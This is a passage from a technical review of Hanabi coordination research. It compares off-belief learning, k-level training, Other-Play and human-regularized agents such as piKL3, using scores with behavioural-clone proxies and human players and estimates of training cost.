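| 4 | 24.03 (0.91%) | 24.22 (0.21%) | 24.29 (0.16%) |
| 5 | 23.99 (1.28%) | 24.24 (0.12%) | 24.30 (0.16%) |

The ordinary agents stop improving with strangers after level 3. The gaps imply that their self-play scores still rise, from about 24.20 at level 3 to 24.30 at level 5, as one would expect if they were developing private habits. Off-team agents keep improving both in self-play and with strangers. Their advantage at level 5 is only about 0.3 points because even the ordinary agents score close to the maximum.

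These ordinary agents already beat the original ones from 2021, which scored 23.68 at level 3. Training all the levels together probably explains the improvement, since a level-4 baseline that Cui and colleagues trained one level at a time scored 23.66, close to the original 23.76.

In the second experiment, new agents practised on 3,200 recorded games from a particular partner, which made up half of their training games. Agents trained on recordings of Rank Bot scored 15.66 with it, compared with 14.47 for the ordinary agents. Agents trained on recordings of a human proxy scored 16.64 with the proxy, compared with 16.19 for the ordinary agents. Neither gain is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Recordings of Rank Bot raised scores with the proxy by only 0.17, and recordings of the proxy didn't help with Rank Bot, so the benefit seems mostly specific to the recorded partner.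 Cross-play scores hardly changed.

Cui and colleagues also counted the games in which a team lost all its lives. With Rank Bot, the total fell from 6,891 to 6,048, apparently out of 25,000 games. Losses caused by the trained agent fell by 25%, from 1,619 to 1,208. Rank Bot caused the other losses, presumably by misreading the agent's hints. Covariate shift in the agent can therefore explain only a minority of the losses, and most would need a different remedy.

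### Changing the code as well as the seed

All of these cross-play scores come from agents that share code, so some of the agreement may come from details of the program. Treutlein and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't share code.

Wolski and colleagues looked for this effect by changing the program. They tested Other-Play in Yokai, with each agent learning by PPO. They started with three types of network and two sizes of entropy bonus, then varied these details:

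- how the learning rate changes during training
- whether the program limits the size of certain updates
- how it sets the initial weights
- how many hidden layers the network has
- how many batches it splits its data into
- how much it discounts later rewards
- how far it relies on estimated future rewards instead of observed ones (a setting called $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$).

Wolski and colleagues trained each of the resulting 22 implementations with eight seeds, for a total of 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). They conclude that, for Other-Play, cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding test of cross-play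 between implementations.

The result is encouraging, but it does not rule out a loss of roughly 0.3 points, or 6 to 7% of the score. The original level-4 off-belief agents lose only 1.4% of their score when they play with unfamiliar partners instead of their own, so an effect large enough to matter for them could go undetected here. The 11 implementations also all follow one team's interpretation of Other-Play, including its choice of symmetries, and independent teams might interpret the method differently.

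Wolski and colleagues didn't test off-belief learning, which they name as an open question along with Q-learning and other tasks. Sharing code could also be most misleading for this method. Other-Play agents lost some points even with partners from their own implementation, so sharing code did not give them perfect agreement. Off-belief agents agree almost perfectly, and nobody has shown how much of that agreement would remain between different implementations.

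Computing time is a serious obstacle. A run in the Yokai study took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025), a revised version of the paper by Forkel and colleagues, reports that one run of their six-level off-belief hierarchy takes more than 240 hours. At that rate, 176 runs would take almost five years on a single processor.

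An easier test would pair JAX-OBL agents with the original ones. JAX-OBL is the closest thing to a second implementation, but Forkel and colleagues report only how its runs play with each other. The two versions aren't fully independent, since JAX-OBL uses the same belief model design and, like the original, starts each level from the weights of the one below. They may also differ in effective temperature, in which case the theory doesn't predict identical policies. Still, good scores between the two versions would be much stronger evidence than good scores between runs of the same version.

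Other methods can be very sensitive to implementation details in Hanabi. Yu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD and got a cross-play score of 11.35, lower than the 14.12 of SAD alone. Hu and colleagues' version of Other-Play scored 21.77. They used a faster training system and added a task that they found improves cross-play, predicting which cards were playable.

The high-entropy agents also depend on the right settings. With an entropy bonus of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues lowered $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ from 0.9 to 0.8, which makes training rely more on estimated rewards. The self-play score stayed at about 24.5, but the cross-play score fell from 24.48 to 16.18, with a large uncertainty of 7.37. Choosing between the settings by self-play alone would have led to the worse one. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimates can favour one colour over another and so lead the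 agents to develop a private code.

### What agreement between seeds can show

Poor cross-play between seeds is fairly strong evidence against a method, because agents from designers who also write their own code will rarely coordinate better than seeds of the same code. In one exception, agents that Yu and colleagues trained with a method called VDN averaged 7.70 with agents from other VDN runs but 9.97 with agents from two other methods.

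Good cross-play scores are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues paired 30 agents in all 900 combinations and measured how often each agent's new partner would have chosen the same action as its training partner. This similarity correlated strongly with the score (0.87 to 0.91, depending on the method). A high average may therefore mean little more than that the runs are similar, for whatever reason.

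Five training runs give 20 pairings if each agent plays in both seats, but one unusual run appears in eight of them. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual formula for the standard error treats the pairings as independent, so the published uncertainties for off-belief learning are probably too small. The average is still unbiased. They recommend using each run in only one pairing, so five independent scores require ten runs, though they couldn't do this for their own main Hanabi results.

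A small set of runs can also miss a rare convention. One of the twelve original Other-Play runs signalled with colours instead of ranks. If that is the true rate, five new runs would include no such agent about 65% of the time, making the method look more consistent than it is.

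## Anchoring the reasoning in records of human play

Agreement between its own training runs is not enough for an agent that will play mostly with people, because people bring conventions that the agent can't always work out from the rules. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the customs of human drivers even if self-play would settle on another solution. Off-belief learning and level-k training both begin with a player that acts at random. An agent can instead begin with a model of how people play and improve on it while staying close to it.

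### Copying people, then responding to the copy

The simplest model of this kind comes from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do next. The records supply pairs of histories and human actions, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_{BC}(a_t \mid \tau^i_t).$$

To play a game, the clone picks the action it considers most likely.

Designers can then freeze the clone and use reinforcement learning to train a second agent to play with it. This agent learns a best response to the clone, which makes it a level-1 player whose level 0 is modelled on people. The clone reacts to hints from the start of training, and the designer no longer has to guess how level 0 behaves.

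If the clone were perfect, an agent trained to play with it would be the best possible partner for the people in the records. But a clone learns little about positions that people rarely reach, and its own mistakes lead it into them. Suppose that on 2% of its turns, the clone makes a move no person would make. Over 30 turns, that happens at least once in 45% of games, and the clone then has few human examples to guide it.

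The second agent can make this worse, because it learns whatever works with this particular clone. It might find that a hint people never give happens to make the clone play the right card, even though the same hint would confuse a person. Sequential k-level agents had a similar problem after training with one frozen partner.

Clones can also play worse than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues describe a chess clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 that plays below their level, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Clones of weaker players, however, can beat the people they learned from, because copying many players averages out individual mistakes.

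### How strongly to hold on to human habits

Jacob and colleagues add planning to a clone, but charge the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_H(a)},$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human model, $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of an action, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from human play. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the agent favours actions that people hardly ever take. The solution is

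$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_H(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

If people chose all actions equally often, this would be the softmax formula from off-belief learning with $\lambda$ as the temperature.

Suppose a hint has just pointed out one of the agent's cards. In this position, people play the card 90% of the time and give a hint 10% of the time. The agent estimates that the team will finish with 18 points if it plays the card and 18.5 if it hints.

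- **Small $\lambda$.** At $\lambda = 0.1$, the half-point advantage multiplies the odds of hinting by $e^{5} \approx 148$. The agent hints 94% of the time.
- **Large $\lambda$.** At $\lambda = 2$, the same advantage multiplies the odds by only $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$. The agent hints 12% of the time, almost as rarely as people do.

Even with a large $\lambda$, the agent almost always avoids disastrous plays. At $\lambda = 2$, it hints more than 99.9% of the time when playing the card would lose the last life and reduce the score to zero.

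In cooperative games, the agent can take the action with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_H(a)$. In the example, it chooses hinting over the human favourite only if hinting is better by more than 0.22 points at $\lambda = 0.1$, or 4.4 points at $\lambda = 2$.

Adding some search also helps a clone predict human moves. In chess, the clone of the strongest players predicted 53.2% of their moves on its own, 54.3% with moderately regularised search and 52.4% with the weakest regularisation that Jacob and colleagues tried. In Go, the figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. The differences are small but well outside the standard error of about 0.1 points. They fit the idea that strong players look ahead, which a clone can't fully reproduce by recognising positions.

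### A human model with several skill levels

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea in three stages to build piKL3, a Hanabi agent. They started with about 240,000 two-player games from the online platform BoardGameArena, without removing the bad ones. The training games averaged 15.88 points.

Their clone predicted 63.6% of the moves in unseen games and averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. It beat the average score in its training data partly because it always took the most likely action, and probably also because its partner always played the same way it did, which wasn't true for the people in the records. So the clone wasn't weak on average, but it didn't represent the strongest players well.

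The first stage produces a better range of human models:

1. A belief model learns to predict hidden cards from games that the clone plays with itself.
2. Two players start a new game, and each draws its own $\lambda$ from a distribution centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10.
3. On every turn, the player samples hands from the belief model and simulates 10,000 continuations, divided equally among its legal actions. The simulations assume that everyone follows the clone afterwards.
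4. The player combines the resulting values with the clone's probabilities and chooses an action.
5. After 250,000 such games, a new network learns to imitate them. It receives the centre of each player's $\lambda$ distribution as an input, so it can play at different skill levels.

The main difference from off-belief learning is the belief model. Unlike a random base policy, a human model doesn't cancel out of the belief, so a hint keeps the meaning people give it.

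Each player in these games wrongly assumes that its partner isn't searching. Their beliefs are still roughly right because both players stay close to the same clone. One round was enough. The new model scored 21.81 with copies of itself at the highest $\lambda$ setting and 22.66 at the lowest. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

### Training a partner and searching during play

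In the second stage, a new agent learns to play with the improved human model, which switches skill level from game to game. The agent learns by Q-learning, but its targets assume that its next action will be

$$a' = \arg\max_a\big[Q(a \mid \tau^i) + \lambda \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid \tau^i)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. This makes human habits decide between actions of nearly equal value, so the agent has less reason to adopt an odd hint that gains a tenth of a point with one network. It scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with the human model, depending on the model's skill setting.

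For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response to the original clone, with no penalty for unusual play. It scored 23.19 with the clone, which they consider suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The score alone doesn't prove overfitting, since a strong player would raise a weak partner's score anyway.

In the third stage, which takes place during the game, piKL3 simulates 5,000 continuations before each move, assuming that its partner behaves like the human model. It combines the results with the trained agent's preferences at $\lambda = 2$, so in most positions it does what the trained agent would have done. In an unfamiliar position, where the network might make a move that loses the last life, simulating a few moves is enough to reveal the mistake.

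### One game each with 56 strangers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

Nobody could chat, and random usernames concealed who was human. The agents also paused before moving, and paused longer when they were less certain. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table gives average scores with standard errors, grouped by how the testers rated themselves.

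| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

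Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts when playing with unknown partners. It scored 2.6 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 if the scores are independent, so the claim is plausible but not established. A comparison within testers might be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one.

The agents' lead seems to come from the 42 testers below expert level, who averaged 11.7 points with a human expert and about 16.5 with either agent. Expert testers did best with other experts, probably because they recognised each other's conventions. An expert who reads those conventions into a beginner's hints may make the same mistake as a level-5 off-belief agent with a level-1 partner.

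This experiment gives almost no reason to prefer piKL3 to the simpler agent. Over all 56 games, piKL3 earned about 25 more points in total, 20 of them in the two games with newcomers. Hu and colleagues agree that the difference isn't significant.

### Repeated games with experts

The researchers suspected that piKL3's advantages would show more clearly with strong players, so they ran a second experiment in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

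| | Ordinary best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% |

The results weakly favour piKL3, with published p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Both values match one-sided tests that treat every game as independent, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The real uncertainty is larger because the same experts played many of the games.

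They are also weak evidence about first meetings, since an expert could get used to each agent over as many as ten games. The experiment compared only the two complete agents, so it can't show which of the three stages helped. Hu and colleagues had too small a budget to test the stages separately.

### Writing conventions into the list of actions

Designers can also use human conventions without recorded games. Fukushima and colleagues mention work that adds human-style conventions to the actions an agent can choose. The designer specifies these conventions by hand instead of letting them develop from grounded play.

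Each convention specifies when a player may start it, which move starts it, when the partner may complete it, and which move completes it. For example, a common rule is that a hint on several cards refers to the newest one. If the partner holds two red cards and the newest is playable, the agent gets the extra option "start this convention", which the program translates into a red hint. The partner, which sees only the hint, then gets the option "complete this convention", which the program translates into playing the newest red card.

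Both agents can still choose ordinary moves, so they have to learn when a convention is worth using. In a small version of Hanabi with two colours and two-card hands, agents that chose among conventions learned faster than agents that chose among ordinary moves. Their final scores were much better with one learning algorithm, but only slightly better with a stronger one. Agents with the ordinary moves and about half of the conventions did almost as well as agents with the full list.

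*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lighter form of guidance, which steers only one of two Hanabi agents towards a human convention. One such convention, "5 Save", prioritizes hints that protect irreplaceable cards. Another, "The Chop", makes discards predictable by specifying which unhinted card to discard, a choice that grounded play leaves open.

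Only someone who knows the conventions can write them down, and the program can't use any that the designer leaves out. Cloning human play also picks up habits that players have never put into words, but it needs far more data.

### Whose habits the records contain

Anchoring an agent to records of human play ties it to the people who played those games. Expert testers scored 23.14 with other experts but only 19.29 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly because experts tend to play on other sites, so few of them appear in the BoardGameArena records.

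Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from one of those other sites, hanab.live. The players all follow the H-Group conventions, a published set of strategies. The 1,858 two-player games they released average 23.37 points, compared with 15.88 for the BoardGameArena training games. Part of this difference must come from selection, because the lowest score in the released games is 13 and the BoardGameArena records include every lost game. Even so, agents anchored in the two collections would start from quite different habits.

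Dizdarević and colleagues trained their human proxies in a similar way to piKL3, but without search. They cloned the players and then continued training in self-play with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{BC} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The first term improves the score, and the second penalises the new policy $\pi$ for giving a low probability to actions that people often take. Self-play gives the network practice in positions missing from the records, while the penalty discourages it from inventing a private code there.

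Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 games, about 2% of their collection, to encourage methods that need less human data. Hu and colleagues say their method's main limit is that it needs a lot of data. A new task may have no records of human play, but off-belief learning can start as soon as there is a simulator.

Records of human play can supply signals that five levels of off-belief learning never produced. Fukushima and Puphal find that the human signals these agents lack are mostly hints that convey information about cards they don't point to. Human records may not be the only source of such signals, since at least one planning algorithm also produces finesses in Hanabi, which are hints of this kind. But an agent whose reasoning is anchored in human records also picks up the arbitrary conventions of the particular community that produced them.

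Designers could also combine the two approaches by using a clone as the base policy for off-belief learning. The agents would then read past hints as people mean them, and the second theorem guarantees that if everyone played the new policy, the team would score at least about as high as it would with the clone. With a human partner, however, the agent would still expect future moves that people might not make, and its own moves could become unfamiliar to them. Training with a model of people addresses the first problem, and a penalty for departing from human play directly addresses the second.

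## Results with human proxies and human players

A network trained on human games (a clone) can also serve as a test partner. It is hard to collect many games with people (the 56 strangers in the piKL3 study played only one game with each agent), while a clone can play thousands. The papers that introduced off-belief learning and synchronous k-level training therefore use a clone as a human proxy and report no games with people.

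### Clone Bot

Hu and colleagues built the human proxy, a behavioural clone called Clone Bot, from 240,954 two-player and 113,900 three-player games played on BoardGameArena. During training, they shuffled the five colours at random, so that each recorded game could provide many equivalent examples. This raised Clone Bot's average score with copies of itself from 19.93 to 21.01 with two players and from 13.07 to 17.46 with three.

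The researchers kept the version of the clone that scored highest in self-play. This favours a clone that cooperates well with itself, which may not be the one that plays most like a person.

The table shows average scores with Clone Bot. The k-level and cognitive hierarchy agents are at level 5.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 0.83 ± 0.31 | |
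| Other-Play | 8.55 ± 0.48 | 12.18 ± 0.25 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 13.10 ± 0.42 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 16.03 ± 0.14 | 14.09 ± 0.48 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 16.54 ± 0.28 | 13.96 ± 0.47 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 16.76 ± 0.16 | 13.88 ± 0.47 |
| Sequential k-level | 13.03 ± 1.91 | |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy | 14.59 ± 0.25 | |
| Synchronous k-level | 15.86 ± 0.23 | |
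| SyKLRBR | 16.59 ± 0.16 | |

With two players, even the grounded level-1 agents score 5 points more than Other-Play, whose rank-based conventions don't match the mixture of colour and rank hints in the human games. Level-2 agents, which learn that partners tend to hint at useful cards, gain another 2.5 points, and the next two levels together add only 0.7.

The best agents still score over 4 points lower with Clone Bot than Clone Bot scores with itself. An agent trained directly with a similar clone scored over 23 with that clone, so a good player who knew Clone Bot's habits could do much better than these agents.

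In three-player games, the off-belief score peaks at level 2, but the peak may be chance, because the drop from there to level 4 is 0.21 points, less than half the uncertainty in either score. Half of the teams had two Clone Bots and one other agent, and half had one Clone Bot and two copies of the other agent. Every team therefore had two players that interpreted moves the same way. This makes the three-player test easier in this respect than the two-player test, and may be why Other-Play does better in it.

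### Was SyKLRBR the state of the art?

Cui and colleagues describe SyKLRBR's score of 16.59 with human proxies as state of the art. They list level-4 off-belief learning at 16.00, but the off-belief paper reports 16.76, which would put SyKLRBR slightly behind.

The two papers also report different amounts of training data for Clone Bot, 240,954 two-player games in one and 208,974 in the other. Yet both give identical scores and uncertainties for Other-Play and sequential k-level training when paired with Clone Bot. Those scores should differ too if different clones caused the score discrepancy. The papers also agree on all the other scores of the level-4 off-belief agents.

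One paper may therefore contain a figure from an older round of tests. Cui and colleagues give two scores for synchronous k-level training, 15.80 in the text and 15.86 in the tables, which suggests that they updated some numbers and missed others. They may instead have retested only some agents with a new clone and carried over the remaining scores, but neither paper has enough detail to tell.

If 16.00 is right, SyKLRBR leads by 0.59 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference. If 16.76 is right, it trails by 0.17, less than one standard error. In the later experiments on off-team learning, ordinary off-belief agents scored 16.19 with a human proxy, which is between the two figures.

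The safest conclusion is that the two methods do about equally well with this kind of proxy, and far better than Other-Play. This is still a good result for SyKLRBR because its set-up is simpler.

### The 2025 coordination challenge

Plain clones are fragile test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues found that when their clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of two-player games and in 66% and 76% of three-player games. An agent paired with such a clone can get a low score because of the clone's mistakes.

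For their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, they therefore trained the clones further in self-play, with the penalty described earlier for departing from human play. The share of lost games fell below 0.4% for every proxy. Playing with copies of themselves, the two proxies for two-player games average scores of 22.55 and 22.97, and the two for three-player games average 20.88 and 21.21.

The proxies run on a server that the organisers control. To test an agent, researchers must register the experiment in advance, and they get one run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

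Dizdarević and colleagues tested a range of agents as baselines. Some learned only from the released games, which include 1,000 training games for each number of players. The table gives each agent's mean score with the proxies, followed by the median in brackets.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
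| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone with regularised self-play | Released games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| PPO self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
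| Clone | Released games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| The proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, in this case 36 agents with four versions each. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, was not trained on Hanabi and chose its moves from a written description of the game. It played only 100 games in each setting, and much newer models now exist, so its scores are only a rough guide to what language models can do.

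Off-belief learning has the highest two-player score of any agent that didn't use the full collection. It scores 1.6 points more than the best response to a small clone and 1.5 points less than the best response to a clone trained on the full collection. On this task, grounded reasoning with a few added levels therefore helped more than a thousand human games but less than a hundred thousand. The full-collection agent also benefited from a training partner that learned from the same games as its test partners, an advantage that wouldn't carry over entirely to people.

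The table has no three-player results for off-belief learning because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player agents. The baselines don't include k-level agents in either setting.

A lost game scores zero, so frequent losses can pull the mean well below the median. Other-Play has a two-player median of 19 but a mean of just under 14. It coordinates well in most games but apparently loses a large minority outright. The mean and median for off-belief learning are only a point apart.

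### Predicting people and playing with them

The second test in the challenge measures how well an agent predicts human moves, which is a different ability from playing well with the human proxies. The clone of the released games predicts human moves better than off-belief learning does, with a cross-entropy of 0.86 against 1.33. If these figures use natural logarithms, the clone typically gives the move a person made a probability of about 42%, and the off-belief agent about 26%. But when playing with the proxies, the clone scores 2.12 and the off-belief agent scores 21.04.

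This makes sense if a few bad moves can ruin a game. The clone matches human moves more often on average, but it was trained on too few games to handle unusual situations, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. The off-belief agent's moves often differ from those a person would choose, but its partner can usually make sense of them.

The same distinction applies to judging how closely a proxy resembles a human player. A proxy can predict most human moves and still respond to an unfamiliar partner in a way no person would.

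### How human are the proxies?

Dizdarević and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that their proxies kept the human conventions. They first paired the proxies with the original clones. In three-player games, one clone scored 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies evidently understood its hints. As a control, they trained the same clone further through self-play without the penalty for departing from human play, and the resulting agent scored only 6.93 with two proxies.

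This is good evidence that the penalty preserved the clone's conventions. It can't show whether the clone had learned them correctly, because the clone and the proxy learned from the same records.

In unseen two-player human games, the proxies' first choice matches the human move 63% of the time, compared with about 67% for the clones. The self-play training that made the proxies stronger players also made them slightly worse at imitating humans. The human move is among the proxy's four most likely moves 95% of the time.

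A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since several moves may be equally sensible. But even a low mismatch rate adds up over a game. Each person makes about 33 moves in a two-player game, so if the 5% of human moves that the proxy ranked outside its top four were spread evenly, more than four games in five would contain at least one.

The proxies also score close to people on two summary measures of behaviour. The first is the share of a card's two attributes (colour and rank) that a player knows when playing it. In two-player games, people average 0.44 and the proxies 0.43 and 0.44. The second is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available. People do so on 47% of such turns, and the proxies on 45% and 48%.

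The close match between these figures is only weak evidence of shared conventions. An agent that knew only the colour of each card it played would score 0.5 on the first measure, and so would an agent that knew only the rank. Those two agents could also hint equally often and still play very badly together.

Finally, Dizdarević and colleagues went through a recorded game between proxies move by move. Most of the moves follow the H-Group conventions, and the researchers consider the mistakes human-like because they mostly come from confusing one convention with another. In one case, a proxy should have played a blue 3 but instead gave two hints and discarded a card on its next three turns. An experienced player might miss such a play once, but missing it three times in a row seems less typical.

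None of these tests would easily detect the loss of a rare convention. In the released two-player games, Fukushima and Puphal find that about 1.9% of plays come right after a hint that pointed out a different card. These plays reflect some of the most distinctive human signals, since they fail at least 40 percentage points less often than expected from the literal odds. But because only about a third of all moves are plays, a clone that missed these signals entirely, both when giving hints and when acting on them, would lose little more than one percentage point of accuracy.

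### Which people the proxies represent

Level-4 off-belief learning scores 16.76 with Clone Bot and 21.04 with the two-player challenge proxies. Other-Play also scores lower with Clone Bot (8.55) than with the proxies (13.91), although the two tests used different versions of Other-Play.

Part of the difference must come from how the proxies were built, since extra self-play training taught the challenge proxies to keep their lives in unfamiliar positions. The human players also differ, and the H-Group conventions may happen to be closer than the habits of BoardGameArena players to the conventions of off-belief agents. The published scores don't separate these explanations. Separating them would require building both kinds of proxy from the same records.

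The challenge proxies probably represent people at their best. The lowest two-player score in the full collection is 1, so the collection apparently contains no games in which a team lost all its lives. The average is 23.09, compared with the 18.52 that Fukushima and Puphal report for a separate sample from the same website, which covered players of all skill levels. They also point out that this community teaches its conventions, so its games show how people play after instruction.

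A proxy trained on such games learns from many examples of two people who know the same system, but few examples of what people do when a partner ignores it. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that their proxies can still respond to an unusual partner because the proxies' moves depend on the whole history of the game. That is true in principle, but a network can learn the human response only if the game records contain it.

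### Equal scores and unequal preferences

Tests with people can also measure things that tests with a clone can't. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. At the time, SmartBot had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent (23.0 points), and Other-Play had the best cross-play record of any agent.

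Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The order varied between participants, who didn't know which agent they were playing with. After every game, they rated statements about the agent and the team on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The scores didn't differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the more reliable partner and the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner, and some participants said Other-Play was less work because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

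The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, all chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. They did so even though their totals over three games were higher with Other-Play (57, 68 and 70) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35).

The agents may not have been equally good partners for everyone, even though their scores didn't differ significantly. Of the five participants whose totals differed most, four did better with Other-Play and one with SmartBot, all by at least 28 points over three games. With so much variation among 29 people, the study could have detected only a large average difference.

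Experience affected the ratings more clearly than the scores. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when they can't interpret their partner's moves.

They also report that experience correlated significantly with the score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. The two correlations are 0.25 and 0.19, too close to tell apart with 87 games per agent. (The published p-value of 0.0023 for SmartBot also seems to be a misprint, since a correlation of that size in 87 games gives about 0.02.)

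The study tested only one rule-based agent and one learned agent, so it can't show that people prefer rules to learning in general. People may have disliked the arbitrary conventions that Other-Play agents can keep, rather than the training method. The experiment didn't include off-belief agents, which act on the literal content of hints and might have avoided the complaint about wasted information.

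Siu and colleagues also list earlier results with two rule-based agents based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and informative. Both averaged about 15 points in experiments that together involved hundreds of people. Like off-belief learning at level 2, these agents assume that a partner gives hints for a good reason. Their scores show that this assumption can work with real players, though the experiments differed too much to compare the scores directly with those of other agents.

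### A score with a clone and a score with a person

A few agents have played with both clones and people, and their scores with people can be higher or lower than their scores with clones. The ordinary best response in the piKL3 study scored 23.19 with the clone it trained with but 16.73 with 56 human strangers. Other-Play scored 8.55 with Clone Bot, but Siu and colleagues cite an average of 15.8 with people.

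The best response did worse with the strangers because it had trained with that particular clone and many of the strangers were beginners.

The comparison for Other-Play is rougher. The human score comes from the board game club experiment described at the start, which used only two shuffles of the deck and a different Other-Play agent from the Clone Bot test. Its scoring also probably gave credit for cards played before the last life was lost, whereas Clone Bot's games counted as zero if all lives were lost. Even so, a person may notice that a partner's hints mean something unusual and become more careful, while a clone that has rarely seen such a partner may keep playing the wrong cards.

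Proxies seem more reliable for detecting large differences between methods. In the board game club, Other-Play scored well above the ordinary self-play agent, which averaged 9.15, and Clone Bot also does much better with Other-Play than with the self-play method SAD. Relying on a proxy to judge a half-point difference, like the one between SyKLRBR and off-belief learning, would be unwise, because changing the proxy moves scores by 4 or 5 points.

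Hu and colleagues call it only "probable" that off-belief agents would play much better with people than Other-Play does. The case is reasonable, since off-belief agents lead by a wide margin with both kinds of proxy, but the proxies haven't been checked against people either. Dizdarević and colleagues leave that test to future work. They suggest having people play with both the proxies and other humans, so that researchers can compare the scores and the players' impressions.

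Such a test should probably last more than one game. Siu and colleagues found that scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, and they attribute this to people adapting to the agents. The proxies' networks don't change between games, so they can't reproduce this. Hu and colleagues add that people often adapt to a partner within a single game and even introduce new conventions as they play. Off-belief learning doesn't capture this. They also note that people try to discard in a way their partner can predict, another habit their agents lack.

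## What the methods cost and what a task must provide

Off-belief agents don't adapt to people during play, so they have to learn everything beforehand. This takes a lot of computing because every level needs both a belief model and a policy, and these are trained one after another. Four levels take eight rounds of training.

### Hardware and hours

Hu and colleagues ran 6,400 Hanabi games at once on 40 processor cores. Two graphics processors (GPUs) computed the players' moves, a third updated the policy, and one or two more ran the belief model. Hu and colleagues don't say how long each level took to train. The only training time they give, 40 hours, is for ordinary self-play agents.

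JAX-OBL, the newer implementation, takes more than 240 hours to train six levels, which also averages more than 40 hours per level. If the original policies took 40 hours each, training four levels took 640 to 800 GPU-hours, plus the time for the belief models.

Cui and colleagues report that each level of k-level training ran for 24 hours and that each machine had 30 processor cores and two GPUs. The table is based on the assumption that SyKLRBR's best response had its own machine.

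| Method | Machines | Total time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential k-level, five levels | 1 | 120 hours | 240 |
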